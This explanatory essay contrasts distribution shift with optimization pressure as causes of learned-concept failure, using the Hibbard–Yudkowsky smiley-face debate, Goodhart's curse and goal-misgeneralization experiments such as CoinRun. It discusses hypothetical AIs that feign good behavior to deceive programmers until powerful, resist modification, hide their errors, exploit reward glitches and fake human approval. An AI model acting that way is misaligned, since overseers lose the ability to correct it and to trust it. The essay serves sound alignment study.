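# Distribution shift and optimization pressure as two ways a learned concept can fail

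## How a learned concept can differ from the intended one

A machine-learning system can learn a concept from labeled examples, without anyone writing down a definition. For example, a program trained on several thousand photographs, each labeled "smile" or "not smile", will produce a rule for labeling new ones. The classification that the labelers had in mind is the *intended concept*, and the one that the trained system applies is the *learned concept*. The two agree on most photographs. A photograph or set of photographs on which they differ is a *divergence*.

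A difference between the learned concept and the intended one does no harm until the system meets an input on which they disagree, which can happen in two ways. Under *distribution shift*, the system meets inputs that differ from its training examples for reasons unrelated to how it will score them, such as a new camera or a different country. Under *optimization pressure*, a search for high-scoring inputs finds ones that the system misjudges. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiling people might fill space with tiny smiley faces, and it is not obvious which of the two his argument depends on.

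### Training, testing and what test accuracy guarantees

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes the standard setup, which assumes that each photograph and its label are drawn together, independently of the others, from one unknown but fixed probability distribution. The process that supplies the training examples is called the *training distribution*. In the smile case, it might be the mixture of faces, lighting and cameras found on a photo-sharing site that year. The developers divide their photographs into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit candidate rules to the training set, use the validation set to choose among them, and leave the test set unused until the choice is final. The share of test photographs that the chosen rule mislabels then estimates its true error, which is the probability that it mislabels a new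 photograph from the same distribution.

The estimate comes with a guarantee. For a rule fixed before the test and n test photographs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 test photographs and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.015. If a smile classifier mislabels 3 percent of the test photographs, the developers can put its true error at 4.5 percent or less. A bound calculated this way will be too low at most one time in a hundred.

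Locking the test set away matters because choosing a rule by its test score makes the rule look better than it is. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. When developers pick the best of M rules on the same photographs, the formula corrects for this by replacing 1/δ with M/δ. The correction is mild, since choosing among a thousand rules widens the margin in the example from 1.5 to about 2.4 percentage points. The formula has no such correction for selecting the photographs by their score.

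*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that the guarantee holds for any rule, training method and training set. The guarantee requires only that the test photographs come independently from the distribution that the rule will face in use. Whether they do depends on how they were collected, and nobody can tell from the test score alone.

A guarantee of low error also applies only to the average over the distribution. A classifier with a true error of 1 percent may mislabel one in a hundred photographs of every kind, or every photograph of one kind that makes up 1 percent of the distribution. Its expected test score is the same in both cases.

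### Inductive bias

Training examples alone never determine a single rule. If two rules label all the training photographs identically, the learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), used the word "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. Researchers now usually call this *inductive bias*. Every learner needs one because, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), deductive logic alone implies no relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not.

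*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a small example in which a high-order polynomial is fitted to data points that lie on a straight line. Very many curves pass through all the points, most of them wiggling wildly in between. With a penalty that grows with the order of each term, training settles on the straight line, because it fits as well as any of the curves and has the lowest penalty. The penalty only affects the choice among curves that fit equally well, so the higher-order terms would still be used if the data curved.

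Neural networks have a similar preference for simple functions, which *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes as an intuitive explanation of why they generalize on real-world data. But the simplest rule that fits the photographs may have little to do with smiling. Delzer and Bender (2026) created such a case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* by adding a watermark to the lower right corner of celebrity portraits labeled "Smiling" or "Not Smiling." The watermark was mostly opaque on 98 percent of the smiling faces and mostly transparent on 98 percent of the others. A neural network trained on 800 of these pictures labeled 94.0 percent of the validation photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 51.3 percent on 19,400 portraits in which the watermark and the smile had no connection, and was 7.3 percent in the worst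 of the four combinations of expression and watermark.

A rule based only on the watermark would score 98 percent on pictures like the training ones and 50 percent on the balanced set, so the network had learned something close to that rule. The conditions were extreme (few pictures, a nearly perfect correlation, a very easy shortcut), and the result does not show how often ordinary smile classifiers go wrong. But it clearly shows that the learned concept differed from the intended one, and that the validation score hid the difference because the validation photographs had the same watermarks.

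### Classifiers, reward models and agents

A *classifier* takes an input and returns a label, usually based on a score such as a 0.93 probability of a smile. Whoever uses the classifier decides what to do with the output.

A *reward model* also returns a score, but that score is used to train another system. For example, raters might judge images by how well they show a smile, and a reward model might learn to predict their judgments. An image generator then produces pictures, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring pictures more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop for language models, with text responses in place of pictures, and calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preference". Unlike in a plain classifier, the learned concept influences which inputs the model later scores.

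*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, uses *agent* to mean a system that pursues goals through a series of actions. In the paper, "has goals" means only that the system optimizes some objective function, without implying wishes or consciousness. A robot with a camera would be an agent if it chose its movements to raise the smile score of whatever the camera sees.

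Optimizing a score means either generating options and keeping the ones that score higher, or repeatedly adjusting behavior in whichever direction raises the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) represents the strength of this optimization with a parameter. As the parameter shrinks toward zero, optimization gets stronger, and what survives selection is concentrated where the score is high.

The strength of optimization matters even when the classifier and the pool of photographs stay the same. Suppose a million photographs come from the training distribution, and the classifier scores ten that show no smile above all the rest. A photograph picked at random will be one of the ten once in 100,000 tries. The highest scorer among 100 random photographs will be one of the ten about once in a thousand tries. With 10,000 draws the chance is about one in ten, and with 100,000 it is about two in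 three. A search of the whole million will always select one of the ten. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss all ten.

An agent's learned concept need not exist as an explicit score and may show only in what the agent does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models this with a true goal, a proxy goal, and training levels that nearly all fail to distinguish the two. Most deployment levels do distinguish them, and an agent that has learned the proxy goal still pursues it competently there. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The usual example is the video game CoinRun, in which agents trained to reach a coin ran past it once it was no longer at the end of the level.

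### Two questions about a misjudged input

When the system gets an input wrong, one can ask whether the input was unlike the training data and whether something selected it because it scores high. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Unselected (it turned up for some other reason) | Selected (chosen because it scores high) |
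|---|---|---|
| **Like the training photographs** | An ordinary portrait of someone wincing, which the classifier labels "smile" | A portrait of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones, picked because the classifier gives such faces a high score |
| **Unlike the training photographs** | Smiling men, labeled "not smile" by a classifier that trained on smiles mostly from women | An image with no face in it, which a generator reached by raising the smile score step by step |

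The wincing portrait is the kind of mistake that test error counts, and the guarantee above applies to it in full.

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) searched for small changes to a portrait that would flip a smile classifier's label. They passed each candidate image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to filter out noise and keep the results realistic. The altered portraits suggested that the classifier was using high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. They then tested it on a real person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier labelled the person as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence further. This test doesn't measure how often the classifier makes such errors, but it shows that a search of this kind can lead to an ordinary face that the classifier gets wrong.

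*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) reports on a smile classifier trained on photographs of 40,000 smiling women, 10,000 unsmiling women, 3,000 smiling men and 37,000 unsmiling men. On a test set that roughly reversed this pattern, its accuracy was 80.9 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for a classifier whose training data had no association between sex and smiling. A rule that labeled all women "smile" and all men "not smile" would have scored about 86 percent on the training photographs and 11 percent on the test. So the classifier had mostly learned about smiles and relied only slightly on sex, unlike the watermark network. The example also shows that a shift can occur without new kinds of examples, since the training set included smiling men, but in a smaller proportion than the test set.

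An input can be novel and selected at once, as the faceless image is, and the two conditions can make each other worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple model of how. It writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the quality people care about and s is a spurious component. For the watermark network, q would be the smile and s the opacity of the watermark. While the two go together, pushing r up tends to bring real smiles along. If they come apart in deployment, the same push can move the system toward images with a high s and a low q, and the paper constructs an example in which optimization lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training. Here the shift opens the divergence and the search goes looking for it. A score on held-out training data would miss this. *From Approximation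 to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines a separate quantity, the *reward-model generalization gap*: the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it does on the outputs of the system that has optimized against it.

The table sorts inputs by how they were obtained, and the same flaw in a classifier can appear in several cells. Delzer and Bender's watermark network failed on a balanced test set that nobody had chosen for its scores. They also show a search that changed a smile classifier's label from "Not Smiling" to "Smiling" by making the watermark more opaque while leaving the mouth unchanged. Such searches must be constrained to keep the image realistic. Unconstrained searches tend to produce *adversarial examples*, in which a change that people barely notice flips the label.

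Someone outside the system can also search for inputs that the learned concept gets wrong. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army classifier that was meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. An American tank on a sunny day would fool it by accident. Taylor and colleagues then imagine the Soviets learning of the system and disguising their tanks to look American. The choice of inputs now depends on the classifier's behavior, so the statistical guarantees no longer hold.

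### A correctly learned concept can still be the wrong target

Even if the learned concept of a smile matched the intended one on every possible image, a robot that maximizes smiles in front of its camera might still threaten or drug people to make them smile. The people who labeled the training set would agree that each photograph showed a smile, so neither distribution shift nor optimization pressure would reveal a difference between the two concepts. The developers wanted people to be happy but told the robot to maximize smiles.

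Taylor and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a program learns to play a video game with the score as its reward. If it finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that interested the programmers, because it is correctly maximizing the reward it was given. Learning theory mostly leaves the choice of target to the user. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Missing a fire is then 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best alarm for this house may be the wrong one for a house worth 10,000,000. The user supplies these costs, so more data on fires will not correct them.

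Developers can tell the two failures apart by showing the outcome to the original labelers and asking them the original question. If they answer "that isn't a smile", the system misjudged the concept. If they answer "yes, that's a smile, but it's horrible", the developers chose the wrong target. The diagnosis depends on what the labelers were asked. If the labels had been "good scene" and "bad scene", a high score for the drugged crowd would itself be an error in the learned concept, and more labeled examples might help. With "smile" and "not smile", more examples would only increase the robot's confidence in a classification that is already correct.

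## What the 2008 argument relied on

### Hibbard's proposal

The 2008 argument began as a criticism of one paragraph in a computer graphics magazine. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) considered how people could stay safe around machines far more intelligent than themselves. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He wanted to give the machines values instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future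 happiness and act on the predictions.

Under Hibbard's proposal, a concept that a weak system had learned from examples would become the permanent goal of a strong one. He warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, but that danger comes from choosing the wrong target. He did not discuss whether the recognizer might go wrong, and he used the example of a loophole-hunting lawyer only to argue against written laws.

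By May 2003, Yudkowsky had objected in a mailing-list message, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in reply, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's criterion. He argued that the AI would appear to work until it could physically replace people with mannequins, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight. In the quoted lines, Yudkowsky assumed without giving a reason that a recognizer trained on people would accept a mannequin, and described what a powerful system would then build.

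The next year, Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning. He thought this was safer because the world was changing, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence". One set of processes would learn to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognized. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as the reward.

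The revision addresses distribution shift, since a recognizer that keeps collecting human judgments can adapt as the world changes. It does much less about a system that looks for easy ways to earn those judgments. Hibbard did guard against particular bad tradeoffs, for example by giving long-term happiness a heavy weight and by continuing to count dead people at the maximally unhappy value.

### The emails of June 2006

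On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent drafts of two book chapters to several mailing lists, in a message headed *Two draft papers*, and invited readers to point out gross mistakes. In one draft, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 paragraph and suggested that an AI built that way might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) sent three complaints the next day. He objected that Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about a failed army neural network, though Hibbard had never proposed using neural networks, that Yudkowsky had ignored the 2004 revision, and that he had assumed a poor implementation. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than any person, and it would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces.

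Yudkowsky (2006) answered on 6 June that the army network illustrated a general problem with supervised learning (learning from labeled examples). A network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong thing from the same photographs. He then explained why training would not prevent the smiley faces. While the AI is young, it cannot fill the galaxy with them, so it never receives the correction "not a smile". Once it is a superintelligence, people's "frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces".

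That explanation involves both ways a learned concept can fail. The wrong label comes from distribution shift, because the training examples contained no molecular smiley faces. The vast number of these faces and the failure of late corrections both come from optimization pressure.

In his email of 7 June, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence and claiming that it can produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness. Hibbard thought that the army network was simply unintelligent, and that the smiley-face scenario combined general intelligence with one absurdly stupid component. He withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition and asked for a harder test case, in which the superintelligence recognizes people's emotions as accurately as any human does, keeps relearning that skill, and models what makes each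 person happy in the long run.

Yudkowsky replied in an email of 12 June that became the basis for his later essay. He granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but so could a trivial program, since the two images have different pixels. He argued that being able to tell two things apart doesn't mean putting them in different categories. He imagined someone who wanted a detector for cloudy days, trained a network on the army's photographs and labels, and found that it had learned to detect tanks instead. The photographs and labels fit both concepts, so they don't determine which one the network was supposed to learn. Yudkowsky also applied the objection to the 2004 revision. He suggested that if human agreement trains the recognizer, tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

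Hibbard gave his best answer in an email of 15 June. He argued that people rely on broadly shared classifications to know what others mean, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn those classifications if it is rewarded for agreeing with people. He also pointed out that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he relied on a weaker point. He accused Yudkowsky of "obvious contradictory assumptions" for imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human face, and added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

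The charge of contradiction fails because someone can distinguish a chihuahua from a Great Dane and still call both dogs. It has kept its appeal, though. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay critical of Yudkowsky, describes Hibbard's puzzlement as the majority lay opinion. The point about simple networks is true, but training one requires someone to think of smiley faces beforehand and label some.

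The appeal to human consensus seems largely right against distribution shift alone. If a system kept asking people about new cases and they could still correct it, it would learn that molecular smiley faces don't count soon after it encountered the first one. Yudkowsky's objection to the revised proposal needed a system that manufactures the signs of agreement, which takes optimization pressure.

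Another participant, Robin Lee Powell, objected on different grounds that a superintelligence that met all of Hibbard's conditions could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June that most people would not recognize humans in that state as having long-term life satisfaction, and that the superintelligence would share this judgment. He treated the objection as one about misclassification. But Powell's point was that an AI that cares only about making people happy has no reason to care what they say they want, even if it recognizes happiness perfectly.

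### The published chapter

Yudkowsky's chapter appeared two years later in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It still quoted the 2001 paragraph, now with a footnote about Hibbard's response and the two-layer revision. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as his example of *technical failure*, in which code does not do what its programmers think it will. He contrasted this with *philosophical failure*, in which programmers build the wrong thing, so even success would help nobody. Under this classification, the problem with Hibbard's AI is what it would learn, and whether happiness is the right goal is a separate question.

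The chapter's explanation starts with the army story, in which researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and all the photographs of trees alone on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

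By the formula for test error, a perfect score on 100 held-out photographs puts the true error at about 15 percent or less, with 99 percent confidence. The error rate on the Pentagon's photographs was about 50 percent, which bad luck in the test would not explain. The researchers' guarantee applied only to photographs from their own collection, where clouds and tanks always went together, and the Pentagon's photographs came from somewhere else.

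Yudkowsky then asked whether a network trained to separate smiling from frowning human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same "attractor" as a smiling human, treating the two alike. If so, he asked, would a superintelligence with the network's output as its goal tile the galaxy with such pictures? He described the danger as a system that works in a fixed context and fails when the context changes.

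In this case, the context changes because the AI itself grows. During development it may be able to produce smiling human faces only by doing the tasks people set for it. Later, with superhuman intelligence and its own nanotechnology, it "may be able to produce stimuli classified into the same attractor" by covering the galaxy in tiny smiling faces. Hibbard's AI would make the things it then misjudges, whereas the army network only received photographs from the Pentagon.

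The two cases also differ in what happens after the failure. The Pentagon could hand the network back. Yudkowsky argued that people would be very unlikely to be able to modify a superintelligence without its consent, and that the AI would have no reason to report the mistake, because "the code *is* the AI". Programmers could try to write an AI that cares whether they wrote the wrong code, but he regarded that as a separate major technical challenge. His argument therefore adds a premise about lost control that is not part of distribution shift or optimization pressure, and without which the smiley faces would be a serious but fixable bug.

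### *Magical Categories*, step by step

Yudkowsky wrote the essay *Magical Categories* (24 August 2008) to analyze Hibbard's sentence about poor implementations. The essay is longer than the passage in the chapter and supplies most of the theory.

Yudkowsky retold the tank parable to argue that past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success if the training problems and the real ones do not come from "the same independently identically distributed process". This is a textbook case of distribution shift. The parable does not involve optimization pressure, because nobody in it searches for photographs that the network scores highly.

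The story may never have happened. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that he had seen several versions and never found an original source, and in the chapter he called it possibly apocryphal. Taylor and colleagues tell another version, with Soviet and American tanks. Delzer and Bender's watermark network demonstrated the mechanism under controlled conditions, but the parable is not evidence of how often such failures occur or how bad they usually are. A classifier can also lose a guarantee without failing. The smile classifier that trained mostly on smiling women still labeled most photographs correctly after the proportions roughly reversed.

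A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept, in this sense, is any way of sorting all these images into "smile" and "not smile". Each image can go in either group, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

Labeling one image rules out exactly half of these concepts, the ones that give it the other label. After k different images, 2^(2^65,536 − k) concepts remain. A learner with no inductive bias would therefore have to see all 2^65,536 images, a number with almost 20,000 digits, to identify the right concept. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

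This step relies on neither distribution shift nor optimization pressure. It shows that a training set leaves room for an enormous number of divergences, but not where they lie or whether the system will encounter one. For any image outside the training set, whether an ordinary portrait or a molecular smiley face, exactly half of the concepts that fit the training data classify it as a smile. Classifiers nevertheless do well on new portraits, so their inductive bias must favor something close to the right answer there. The count doesn't show whether the same bias gives the right answer for molecular smiley faces.

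Yudkowsky next gave a small example that he had first tried in the email of 12 June 2006. In the essay's version, the AI trains on three smiles as positive examples and on various frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. It then "grows up into a superintelligence, and encounters" eleven new items: frowns, cats, one human smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One rule that fits the training data accepts only the human smile, while another also accepts the molecular smiley faces. Nothing in the training data or the new items favors the rule that people would want.

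The verb "encounters" makes this a case of distribution shift, in which the system comes across smiley faces that already exist. But somebody must have made them, and the list includes factories that could have done it. The example works without specifying who made them, because the two rules classify a molecular smiley face differently wherever it came from.

Where people draw the boundary of "smile" depends on their values and purposes, though they don't notice this influence. Yudkowsky argued that people feel sure a molecular smiley face is not a smile because they know what they want the AI to do. Someone sorting artworks, however, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint.

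He supported this with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. An AI could study pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether switching off her life support was murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case did not influence the labels. This is also distribution shift, because medical technology produced the new case and nobody selected it for its score. It is more troubling than the tank parable because the army's researchers could have photographed tanks in sunshine, while the Greek labelers had no settled answer to give about life support.

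Late in the essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that Friendly AI, his term for AI with reliably good goals, needs only a network that has seen a few good and bad things. "Hook that up to an expected utility maximizer and you're done!" he wrote. An expected utility maximizer chooses whichever action has the highest average score over its possible outcomes. The quoted line is the essay's first explicit mention of optimization, and Yudkowsky did not explain what the maximizer would do to the classifier's mistakes. He compared the plan to programming a chess player by showing a network winning and losing games and having it generate "winning" moves. The comparison is about generating high-scoring things, which a classifier alone never has to do.

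Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if Hibbard's AI learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Yudkowsky thought the AI would seem to work while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Once it became a superintelligence, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and mass-produce copies. As with the robot that drugs people to make them smile, the AI has the correct concept but the wrong target, so neither distribution shift nor optimization pressure explains the failure. In the chapter's terms this is a philosophical failure, although Yudkowsky presented it as a further problem with a proposal he had classified as a technical failure.

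Yudkowsky ended with the 2004 revision. Even if it worked, he wrote, the AI would mass-produce things that resemble, in its own concept space, programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because "hydrogen atoms are easy to make". Optimization pressure explains this failure, since the AI could satisfy its criterion in many ways and picks the one that is easiest to make. The AI still misclassifies the copied programmers, which resemble real ones only "in its conceptspace". But ease of manufacture would be irrelevant if the AI merely came across such objects.

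### Novelty or optimization?

Whenever Yudkowsky explained the misclassification itself, he attributed it to novelty. The AI "never saw a tiny molecular smileyface" in training, and nobody corrected it because no such thing existed yet. The tank parable, the two datasets and the Schiavo case all have this structure. He also told Hibbard that computing power would not help, which makes sense for a mistake caused by missing information.

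Optimization, by contrast, explains why molecular smiley faces come to exist at all, and in such numbers that human smiles no longer matter. A superintelligence that only labeled photographs for an archive might still have a learned concept that includes smiley faces, but it would have no reason to build any, and the archive might never contain one.

If the AI were a maximizer but its training set included thousands of molecular smiley faces labeled "not a smile", novelty could no longer explain a mistake about smiley faces. The AI would instead produce other easily made objects that its concept wrongly accepted, perhaps the mannequins of 2003. Yudkowsky called the general problem "unpatchable", though not unsolvable, and repeated that there are no Band-Aids for it. Ordinary distribution shift does not fit that description very well, because a company whose smile classifier fails on a new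 camera can collect photographs from that camera and retrain. Patching becomes hopeless when a search keeps finding new errors.

There is other evidence that optimization was more than a supporting part of the argument. The 2003 objection, in which a powerful AI replaces people with mannequins, was made without the theory of induction that Yudkowsky later used to support it. Novelty also doesn't explain why the smiley faces are molecular in size. A system that maximizes the number of smiles has a good reason to make each one small. And the case where the system learns the concept of a smile perfectly ends in catastrophe even though nothing is misclassified.

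Even the AI's good behavior during development can be explained without novelty. A commenter on the essay argued that an AI which values every smile would gain almost nothing from the few it could get by pleasing programmers, so its main motive for behaving well would be to trick them until it could make smiles in bulk. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2003, when he mentioned an AI that waits because it calculates that it would lose. In the essay and the chapter, he relied mostly on the simpler idea that a young AI lacks the ability.

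Most of this evidence shows that the catastrophe requires optimization. Where Yudkowsky explains the wrong label, he almost always attributes it to novelty, and the evidence does not overturn that explanation. A molecular smiley face is therefore both unlike the training examples and selected for its score, like the image generator's faceless picture. The tank photographs were also unlike the training examples, but they were not selected for their score, so the parable illustrates only the novelty in the case it introduces.

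If novelty were the whole problem, a system that extended "smile" to unfamiliar objects roughly as people do would solve much of it, and critics could point to modern language models' grasp of everyday concepts. But if the AI also searches for high scores, judging nearly all unfamiliar objects correctly may not be enough. The AI could still find one kind of object that it wrongly scores highly and can easily make, and produce that instead of smiley faces.

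### How later readers took it

Jessica Taylor, later lead author on *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, read the argument in 2015 as being about a difference between training and test distributions. She noted that the usual guarantee no longer holds if the test examples come from a different distribution, and asked whether other branches of learning theory offer better guarantees. In online learning, where the system gets the true answer after each guess, mathematicians can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes even if an adversary chooses the examples. But the limit does not restrict when the mistakes happen, so one could fall on a pivotal decision. Under this reading, the danger is a rare but serious error, which can happen even if no maximizer is searching for it.

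Yudkowsky later used the example to illustrate failure under optimization pressure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, concerns an AI that optimizes a measure U, which people hope will match their true values V. A strong search for high U tends to find cases where U overestimates V, much as the top-scoring option in any large set tends to owe part of its score to error (the "optimizer's curse"). The article treats the smile maximizer as an apparent instance, in which tiny molecular smiley faces have the highest U and almost no V.

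The smile example changed between *Magical Categories* and *Goodhart's Curse*. In the first, the AI was wrong about what a smile is. In the second, smiles are a proxy for happiness, and the two would differ even if the AI classified every smile correctly. Yudkowsky also notes in *Goodhart's Curse* that an AI that optimized true happiness would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though perhaps only one in 10^30 of the possible smiles, while an AI that optimized smiles would produce no happiness. He took this asymmetry as a hint about when the curse applies and wrote that nobody had yet stated the exact conditions convincingly.

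Novelty still matters in this later account. According to the page, a search may be especially likely to end up where the AI learned human values poorly, and a more powerful AI searches a larger space and uncovers divergences that a weaker one never reached. The search itself therefore leads the system to unfamiliar cases. This is close to the "huge context change" of the 2008 chapter, but optimization is now the stated cause.

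By 2018 Yudkowsky was worried about inputs that hardly look novel. He was disagreeing with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plan involved training AI systems to imitate human-level thinking within limits defined by labeled data. Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky, writing about himself in the third person, expected gradient descent (the standard way to train neural networks, by small adjustments) to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function a network learns. He meant special inputs that are absent from the training data and look like typical members of it, but that the network does not label as intended. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive training method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people were trying to build general AI this way.

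A molecular smiley face would plainly look out of place in an album of portraits, but a squiggle might pass for one. A system could label photographs for years without encountering such a squiggle unless something searched for it. The 2018 argument therefore depends on optimization in a way the tank parable did not. One claim remained from the emails to Hibbard, that more computing power would not remove the problem.

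Christiano disputed that. He guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He expected that, with enough of both, training on deliberately misleading images would probably make a network robust to such alterations, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Davis, reviewing the evidence six years later, leaned toward Christiano. He cited experiments by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which small image changes optimized to mislead specially trained networks also changed what people reported seeing. If networks and people go wrong on the same images, their concepts may have similar boundaries, at least for photographs of animals and changes of limited size, though a superintelligence making its own smiley faces would not be restricted to those.

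## Failure on new inputs that nobody selected

A small gap in the training data can cause a large failure when the setting changes, even if nobody is looking for the system's mistakes. Researchers have studied this mostly with agents trained by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Games are useful for this because researchers know what the training levels contained and can change one thing at a time.

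### Two goals that agree in training

Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly all its training mazes. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for the cheese makes the same moves and earns the same reward as one that heads for the corner. Inductive bias therefore largely determines which one training produces, and they behave differently only when the cheese is somewhere else.

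*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this into a definition. Each maze layout is a *level*, and a rule for choosing actions is a *policy*. The cheese is the *true goal* and the corner is the *proxy goal*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. (The return is the total reward, with a discount for delay.)

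A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment, where all other levels are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

For example, take α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, and ignore the discount. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. It averages 0.99 in training and 0.10 in deployment, while a mouse that goes to the cheese averages 1.00 in both. The gap between them grows from 0.01, which a developer would hardly notice, to 0.90.

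Training seldom finds the best policy, so the paper assumes that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. With ε = 0.02, training could produce the corner mouse. The paper proves more generally that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy that training might produce will pursue the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and lose more than βC of the true return. With C = 0.9, the theorem guarantees a loss of more than 0.81 in the example, and the actual loss is 0.90.

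The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible. The mouse that goes to the cheese is also within the tolerance, and the mathematics does not account for the inductive bias that would favor one mouse over the other. It takes an experiment to find out which mouse a real training method produces.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations with neural-network agents. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent sees the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the episode and gives the game's only reward, 10 points.

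In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They then put the coin in a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and a goal misgeneralization when it reached the end of the level without getting the coin. They consider the second kind potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

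An agent that ignored the coin would still hit it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline would predict. The coin apparently still had some influence on their behavior, so "the agent learned to move right" is a good but incomplete summary of the result.

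The researchers also trained agents on sets of levels where some levels had the coin in a random place, which amounts to raising α above zero. With random coins in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. The many different layouts in the original training set had not prevented the failure, because the coin was at the end of every level and so the two goals were never separated.

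### Mazes, gems and keys

In the coin experiment, moving toward an object the agent can see conflicts with moving in a set direction. Langosco and colleagues built three other environments to test whether the failure depends on that particular conflict.

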